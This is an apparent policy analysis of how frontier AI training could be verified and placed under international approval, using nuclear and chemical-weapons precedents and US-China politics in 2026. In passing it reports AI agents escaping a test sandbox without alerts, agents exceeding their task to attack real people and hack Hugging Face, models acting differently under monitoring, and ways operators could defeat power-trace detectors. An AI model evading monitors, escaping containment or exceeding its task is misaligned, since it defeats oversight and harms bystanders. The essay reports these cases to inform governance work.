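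New methods and better data cut the computation needed to develop a model of a given capability by a factor of about three each year, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁶ in about two years and 10²⁵ in about four. Within about two years, a threshold set at a tenth of the computation used in today's largest training runs would therefore miss new models as capable as today's best.

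*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster, by about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running models, so it probably overstates how quickly a training threshold becomes outdated. It is a better guide to limits on AI systems that do research, because those systems are trained models being run. If the same rate held for research, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two, so a spending limit that restrained a company in the first year would barely affect it in the third.

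An approval body could lower its thresholds every year. But it would then have to cover more developers and find smaller sites.

### What is visible from outside

AI chips are the easiest thing to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has catalogued the sites of just 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large facilities.

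Smaller sites are harder to recognise. The times below assume that each chip is an H100, a common Nvidia model, running at 40% of its theoretical speed.

| Chips | Power | What is visible | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 1 month | 10 months |
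| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hotel's or hospital's | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 8 years | 80 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with more than about 10,000 chips. That figure rests on one study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret.

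Electricity records are of limited help. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power, and the records do not show what the chips are computing.

A developer could also spread one run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could train a model together. Twenty such groups would match the largest site in the table if splitting the run did not slow it down, and each would be small enough for satellites to miss. Heavy network traffic between the sites might reveal them. But Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are much smaller than frontier ones, so traffic remains a useful clue for now. Scher and Thiergart would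 therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings.

### What instruments can show inside a data centre

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can learn much more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. They recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 tasks unrelated to AI. From five seconds of current, their software could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights, its learned numbers.

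They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The most effective disguise hid small updates among ordinary inference, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer who escaped detection would still train much more slowly.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite method, training a detector to recognise permitted work and raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but it would mean more than 1,100 false alarms an hour at a site with 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips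 before they investigated.

An operator could also sabotage the detector by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work as a reference. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute reference recording stopped the detector from noticing training that ran alongside inference. The detector still raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have had no warning that it was failing.

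Both experiments used a single chip, while frontier training uses many thousands. Much of later-stage training also consists of a model generating trial answers, which is inference, and AI systems that do research run inference too. Even a perfect detector of training could therefore miss much of the work that goes into a successor.

### What exists, and what it would reveal

Verification methods range from counting chips, which inspectors could start tomorrow, to permissions built into the chips, which nobody has made.

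| Method | Position in late 2026 | Protection for weights and trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming chips | Possible now, given access | Inspectors see the hardware but not its work |
| Power probes | Tested on one chip | Inspectors record only current, which can still leak details |
| Network taps | Designed, with a pilot on one rack | Short fingerprints could replace copies of the data |
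| Rerunning a sample of declared work | Pilot on one rack, with no trusted data centre yet | The work stays in a building that both sides trust |
| Tamper-resistant counters and licences in chips | Years of development needed | The chip could report totals without showing the model |
| Joint digital approval by several governments | No prototype | Governments could sign without receiving the model |
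| Inspectors throughout the company | No new technology needed | Very little |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, 2025) proposes combining specialised devices in data centres with a separate centre that both sides have verified, where they could run checks without exposing private data.

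Companies are now building some of this. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot for tapping a rack of chips and rerunning their work. The startup Lucid Computing runs another test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. These are the developers' own accounts, and a rack is a very small part of a frontier data centre.

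Joint digital approval would come closest to a veto built into hardware, because training could begin only after every required government had cryptographically signed the request. Ansari rates the idea as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when a government does not answer. Engineers would have to build in a default rule for that case, and the choice of default would matter as much as it did in the Iran deal. Chip counters that an operator cannot alter are somewhat closer to being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, so they could not cover most chips before about 2032.

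Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes furthest, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, question staff, and read internal messages, code and computing logs. These inspections could cover research as well as large training runs, and they could start quickly because companies already keep most of these records.

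One objection to admitting a rival's inspectors is that they would learn almost everything. AI Frontiers answers that China and the United States can already steal each other's AI secrets with spies and cyberattacks. That is probably true of many secrets, but theft is slower and less complete than open access to the files. Inspectors might also learn how to sabotage the work. This conflict between monitoring and security has prevented many arms agreements. Amodo would let outsiders check only narrow claims, such as whether certain chips are running inference and not training. This would protect far more secrets, but reviewers would learn far less about whether the research was dangerous.

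### Whether reviewers could judge safety

Engineers who reviewed the design of Iran's Arak reactor could calculate how much plutonium it would make, but nobody can predict with similar confidence what a planned AI model will be able to do. Reviewers would have to rely on tests of its predecessor and of the unfinished model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, reports that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

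Reviewers would also need to know how the AI systems doing the research behaved. A common way to monitor an AI system is to have a second one read its actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that this kind of monitoring was becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that finding, says that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than expected.

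According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take six minutes. When a model does this much work without writing it down, a reviewer has less to read.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict their actions. The monitor saw what they did but not their reasoning. One of the models was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all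 the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring is still useful, but reviewers could not treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing had gone wrong.

Testing can itself go wrong. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. If approvals had depended on those tests, developers would have had to wait weeks or go ahead without them.

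Google DeepMind's statements about its own progress show how much reviewers would depend on the developer for evidence. In October 2026 the company found no significant AI-driven acceleration in its progress. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview the following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI can do a lot of useful work without speeding up the overall trend. But the October finding rested on the company's internal index, and outsiders would need the underlying records to check it.

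### How long approval would take

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Google had released four Gemini 4 models by late November 2026, which suggests that the leading companies are at the fast end of that range. The table compares earlier approvals with a six-month interval between models.

| Decision | Time taken | Share of a six-month interval |
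|---|---|---|
| WHO's change to the smallpox mouse study | About 1 month | 17% |
| Average import proposal under the Iran deal | 50 days | 27% |
| Final design of the Arak reactor (target) | 3 months | 50% |
| Dispute over Japan's Tokai plant in 1977 | About 7 months | 120% |
| First American methyl bromide request | 13 months | 220% |

The quick decisions were mostly about small changes or ordinary equipment. A new frontier model would be more like the Tokai plant, because each new model raises questions that reviewers have not faced before. The Iran deal set no deadline for decisions on new centrifuges.

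A developer that delays could also lose its lead. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that waited 13 months while others continued could fall behind such open-weight models. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this problem. The waiting company could also keep its chips in use by serving customers.

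### A staged gate for AI training

A staged gate would divide the decision, so that reviewers would not have to predict everything before training began.

| Stage | What the developer must do | If reviewers do not answer | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Declare its chips, sites and planned runs | Small experiments continue | The developer has a secret site |
| Start of training | Get approval once a model and its ancestors would exceed the compute threshold | Training does not start | Reviewers misjudge what the plan will produce |
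| Checkpoints | Pass tests after each third of the run | Training pauses | The model hides an ability, or gains it in later training |
| Use in research | Get separate approval before the model works on its successor | The model stays out of research | Research use looks like any other inference |

If reviewers had 30 days for each of the two approvals and 10 days at each of two checkpoints, they could take up to 80 days, or 44% of a six-month interval. They could save some of this time by studying the application while the developer was still testing the previous model.

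The last stage is probably the most valuable, because by then reviewers could test a real model, and their refusal would stop it from speeding up the next round of research. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies at the same point, but under this gate outsiders would decide when the wait ended. Enforcement would also be hardest at this stage. To know whether the model was doing AI research, inspectors would need to read its instructions or the code it wrote, which are some of a company's most sensitive records.

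The gate also lacks the clear physical boundary that helped in Iran, where engineers could simulate a centrifuge but needed permission to build one. An AI model is software from the start. Small experiments that need no approval can show developers how to do a large run with less computing power, perhaps little enough to stay below the threshold. Someone could also copy the finished weights before reviewers reached a decision, and refusing approval afterwards could not recover every copy.

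### Easier or harder than nuclear material

One argument that AI is easier to monitor than nuclear material is that chips can be counted. They are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas inspectors at a plant that processes tonnes of plutonium can miss enough for a bomb because of ordinary measurement error. Even if inspectors lost track of 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000, the missing chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. AI companies also keep detailed logs, and a government can halt a data centre by cutting off its power. Baker estimates that direct inspection would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, if the rules covered only large-scale development in data centres.

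But physical evidence reveals much less about the purpose of AI training than about that of nuclear work. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% or 90%, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspection rules for AI would need continual revision, while those for chemical weapons have largely lasted since 1997. They also report that inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to keep people who can understand the work. AI models also sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, as 凤凰网 reports from AISI's tests.

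The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has also stayed roughly the same, while the compute needed to train a given AI model keeps falling. If a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips for a month today, and efficiency triples each year, the same run would take about 11,000 chips in two years and 3,700 in three. A site with 11,000 chips is close to the limit of satellite detection, and one with 3,700 is well below it. Counting chips is a strong check for now, but it will weaken unless inspectors register most of the world's AI chips before small sites can carry out such runs.

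## Whether the leading AI states would accept outside approval

Registering most of the world's AI chips would require help from the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. Neither had agreed to let outsiders inspect or block a training run.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

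AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. Aguirre (2026) recounts the week in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

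Aguirre counts 22 countries behind the declaration. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), it began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including both Finland's president and prime minister. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, but they did not create one and cannot bind the United States or China.

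Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September. Trump said that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi sounded more interested in safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents.

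Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to prevent misunderstandings, and expects that neither will restrain either country's AI development.

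According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments and AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. In a speech a day later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their new dialogue to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published separate results from the November exchange.

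Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control the technology. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reported a more specific understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he described no way for either side to check this.

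These statements and agreements provide for notification at most, and none gives anyone a right to inspect or approve a training run.

### Proposals for a power to refuse

Several published proposals go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the strictest because it would halt much AI research and development. It sets numerical limits in the treaty itself, although its annotations describe the numbers as guesses. With a fixed limit, there would be no vote when a company wanted to exceed it, so the real power would lie with whoever could change the limit. The United States and China would be bound only if they joined. The annotations acknowledge that governments might prefer to start with smaller steps that keep a halt possible.

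*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give the decision to a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies like Britain's AISI. Above a set amount of compute, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management, and the institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. The voting rule would determine how much control the United States and China gave up. If every institute had to agree to a pause, the American institute alone could block one that affected an American company. If a majority were enough, foreign institutes could stop an American run against Washington's wishes, which is more power than the nuclear powers ever gave anyone over their tests.

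In November, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part proposal on the website Just Security. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. This is closer to inspection than to prior approval, because an auditor who checks compliance has less power than a body that must agree before work starts. Self-interest would have to hold the United States and China to these constraints, and *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each.

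*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a plan in which national regulators could approve training runs, an international agency would monitor the national systems, and an agreement among suppliers would withhold advanced chips from countries that did not join. The US government would still decide whether to approve American runs. The threat of losing chips would put pressure on countries that import them, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

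Foreign governments could also gain some influence without American consent. Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. European governments could not forbid a training run in Texas, but they could ban sales of the resulting model to their citizens. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put similar pressure on countries that had not joined. However, a developer could still use the model in its own research, which is the use that matters most for successor training.

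### What the two powers would give up

A delay or refusal could be very expensive. Suppose a company with annual sales of $60 billion expects a new model to raise them by a quarter, or $15 billion. An 80-day review, which is possible under a staged gate, would cost it about $3.3 billion in sales. A 13-month wait, as long as the first American methyl bromide request took, would cost about $16 billion. A permanent refusal would cost $15 billion every year, and customers might leave for a competitor.

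The military stakes are probably higher. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, target selection, command and control, and autonomous weapons among AI's possible military uses. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and that Trump has said "whoever wins with AI wins".

The US government will, however, restrict its own companies when it makes the decision itself. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. According to War on the Rocks, the order to Anthropic came within about 24 hours, after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the letter from Commerce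 Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern.

Officials in Washington had therefore accepted that national security could outweigh a company's sales. But they had intervened only in the release of finished models. Lawfare distinguishes between licences for acquiring hardware, for training and for deployment. A government that controls deployment can still let its companies train the next model. A foreign body that refused permission to train would impose a much greater restriction, because it would block that next model.

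### Substitutes, rivalry and payment

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds no clear example of major powers restricting development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The older cases fit this fairly well, since the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground in 1963 and American commanders had other ways to deter a chemical attack.

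Whether successor training has a substitute depends on how broadly a treaty defines it. If the treaty stopped all frontier training, the two powers would have only the models they already had. If it restricted only the use of AI systems to do the research, people could continue the work more slowly. The narrower limit would therefore be easier to accept, but less so as AI took over more of the research, because returning to human researchers would then slow the work more.

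Rivalry makes even a narrow limit difficult. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

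Martin and Kelly's claim that restraint is rational depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. In an invented example, each country gets 50 units if both hold back or both race. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe would take 200 units from each country.

| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | 5% | 20% |
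| Chance if both race | 10% | 30% |
| Value of holding back when the rival does too | 50 | 50 |
| Value of racing when the rival holds back | 70 | 40 |
| Value of holding back when the rival races | 10 | −20 |
| Value of racing when the rival races | 30 | −10 |

When the danger is low, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, each prefers to hold back, but only if the other does too. In this example, neither country prefers to race alone once the chance of catastrophe from a single racer exceeds 15%. A government that puts the danger above that level mainly needs evidence that its rival is also holding back. Inspections could provide that evidence without giving either government a veto. If the governments disagree about the danger, inspections alone won't be enough, because one will still want to race.

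Payments could help more with other countries than with these two. The fund that helped to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol had spent only $1.3 billion by 2004, about what the company in the earlier example would lose in a month. Nobody is likely to pay the United States enough to give up frontier AI. Countries without a frontier developer would have less to lose, and might accept limits in return for chips, access to models and a say in how developers test them.

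### What the Hugging Face incident changed

During a test run by OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Aguirre, a UN-backed scientific panel cited the incident in September when it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The Finnish and Norwegian declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also mentions AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

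The incident probably helped to put AI on the agenda, but the governments that could have accepted binding limits agreed only to exchange information. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, a much larger shock, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and the two sides could not agree on a number. In several older cases, a shock led governments to strengthen a weak system they already had. If the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods work, they could become such a system for AI, and a worse incident might then persuade the two powers to add inspections.

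A worse incident could equally make the United States and China less willing to cooperate. If Washington blamed a Chinese model for an attack, it might tighten its chip controls and speed up its own research. Bessent already argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are using.

### Chips as leverage

The United States came closest to a veto over its allies' nuclear programmes by supplying fuel and equipment for them. AI chips give it some of the same power over China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence.

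Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, a rule the US Commerce Department announced in mid-November further restricts China's access to advanced chips, including those in such data centres.

The rule gives Washington a say over who gets the chips but no procedure for judging particular training runs. Washington could add one by granting licences on condition that the customer seek approval for any run above a compute threshold. Such a condition would be easier to enforce on rented chips than on nuclear fuel. If a Chinese company started an unapproved run in a Malaysian data centre, for example, the operator could cut off its access the same day. But this would not help with chips already in China.

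China is also a much less promising target than Japan or South Korea was. It does not rely on American troops, and it is building its own chip industry. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, although he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If China is reluctant to buy the chips it is already allowed, offering more may not persuade it to accept American vetoes. Stricter controls would hurt Chinese developers now but would also give Beijing more reason to replace American suppliers.

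So far, Washington has used its controls to slow China down and has not offered to relax them in exchange for limits on training. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept the controls out of the September talks. It announced the new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China has leverage too, because it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes that dispute. If each country can hurt the other's supply chain, a bargain between them would probably have to bind both.

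Smaller states have some leverage over the United States too. The Netherlands, which joined the September declaration, is home to ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips. In principle, the Dutch government could refuse to export them unless American developers submitted to outside approval. It is unlikely to try, because the Netherlands relies on American military protection, as Japan and South Korea did.

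### Binding each other or binding everyone else

An agreement between the United States and China could restrain their own AI training, or it could mainly stop other countries from catching up. The older cases support giving outsiders different powers under each kind of agreement.

| | The leading states bind each other | The leading states bind everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Closest precedents | Test bans, the Chemical Weapons Convention, smallpox research | Nuclear safeguards, American consent rights, the Iran deal |
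| What states accepted | Shared limits and inspections, with outside approval only for low-stakes work | Inspections almost everywhere, and vetoes over states that were dependent or under pressure |
| Likely version for AI | A shared compute limit that each government enforces at home | Chips only for countries that accept inspection or approval |
| Who would decide on an American run | Washington, within the agreed limit | Washington |
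| Main weakness | A secret run could give one side a lead | The most advanced training continues without limits |

Binding everyone else would probably be easier, because both powers could keep their programmes. The superpowers had a similar shared interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But China is a target of chip controls, so it would first have to become a partner in them. Other governments would also want something in return. Many of those that signed the September declaration want more control over the leading developers, and an arrangement that exempted these developers would give them less.

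This second kind of agreement would also do little about successor training in the short term, because the most advanced work is done in the United States and China. It would matter more later, when better methods let smaller countries train powerful models with fewer chips.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests reconsidering a third option, an international monopoly that would develop AI on behalf of all countries. This would need less intrusive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. The obvious precedent is the 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority, which failed even though only one country had the bomb. Today two rival countries and several private companies would have to hand over their work. The paper concludes that it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation system or verified limits would be most feasible.

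### The American constitutional obstacle

Even a willing president would have to make foreign decisions effective in American law. In *NRDC v. EPA*, a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as law enforceable in American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008, the Supreme Court similarly held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts, although the United States had promised to comply with that court's judgments.

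An AI approval body would raise a harder problem because it might give orders directly to a private company, whereas the methyl bromide decisions limited what an American agency could permit. The company could argue that Congress had given governmental power over Americans to officials whom the president had not appointed and voters could not remove. Congress could reduce this problem in several ways.

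| Legal route | What happens if the international body refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congress bans runs above a threshold, and an American agency may license one only after the body agrees | The American ban stays in force | Courts might still object to foreigners holding the key |
| An American agency decides after hearing the body's advice | The agency normally refuses too | It can ignore the advice |
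| Congress votes on each change to the limits | The new limit binds like any other statute | Congress may act too slowly |
| Companies agree by contract to obey the body, for example when they buy chips | The company breaks its contract if it goes ahead | Companies that do not sign are free to train |

The first route is probably the best way to give the body a real power to refuse training runs. Congress itself would ban unapproved runs, so a court could stop one without enforcing a foreign order. Congress has long passed laws whose effect depends on a later event, and supporters could argue that the body's approval is such an event. Opponents would answer that a foreign committee's judgment about an American company is a decision, not an event. Nobody can be sure which argument would win.

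It would also matter whether negotiators wrote the numerical limits into the treaty itself. The institute's draft treaty includes its thresholds for clarity but suggests that a final version might leave such details for later, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with inspections. Limits in a treaty approved by the Senate would have a much stronger legal position than limits that a council chose afterwards, but fixed limits would soon be out of date.

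In the United States, winning enough votes in Congress may be harder than getting a favourable court ruling. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. An agreement passed as an ordinary law needs only a majority in each house, although Senate procedure usually raises the threshold there to 60 of 100 senators. China's leaders face no comparable obstacle from independent courts or an opposition party, so they could accept a limit more quickly than the US government, but also abandon it with less resistance at home.

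### The case for expecting acceptance

Supporters of outside approval can argue that AI threatens its owners in a way that earlier weapons did not, because a model might escape the control of the company that trained it, while a bomb could be kept in a guarded store. Each government therefore has a reason to restrain its own programme as well as its rival's. Both governments say that AI must remain under human control, the leading American companies have asked for international cooperation, and Washington has already held back American models on security grounds. If another incident convinced both governments that racing was too dangerous, they might accept outside approval for AI even though they refused it for nuclear tests.

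This is a good argument for restraint, but it is weaker evidence that either power would let outsiders decide. A government that fears its own company's model can stop the company, as Washington did in June. Washington needs China's agreement only to make sure that China stops too. Shared limits and inspections could provide that assurance, and the nuclear powers have accepted both. Prior approval would go further by letting a rival delay American research for its own advantage, perhaps by repeatedly asking for more information.

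### The case against it

Sceptics can point out that no state able to supply and defend itself has let a rival veto work it considered vital, and that AI combines high commercial value, wide military use and intense rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to fear nuclear war, yet they dropped the idea of asking each other's permission for peaceful nuclear explosions. China has reason to see American demands for a veto as an attempt to preserve an American lead, much as Molotov saw the Baruch Plan. Trump has rejected international governance of AI outright, and his calls for guardrails have been too vague to bind anyone.

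The historical record is less conclusive than it looks, because it includes few technologies that governments thought could harm them even if no enemy used them. Smallpox is one, and the United States and Russia both accepted outside approval of their research on it, although they had much less to lose by doing so than the leading AI states would. Political positions can also change, sometimes within months. Gorbachev accepted foreign monitors at Soviet test sites 25 years after Khrushchev had refused inspectors. In September Trump wanted no changes, but in November he favoured minimum guardrails.

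This time, states may not have 25 years to wait. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely than not before then. A later president might be more willing to negotiate, but by then each government could have a more capable system to protect and less confidence that it could detect the other's training runs.
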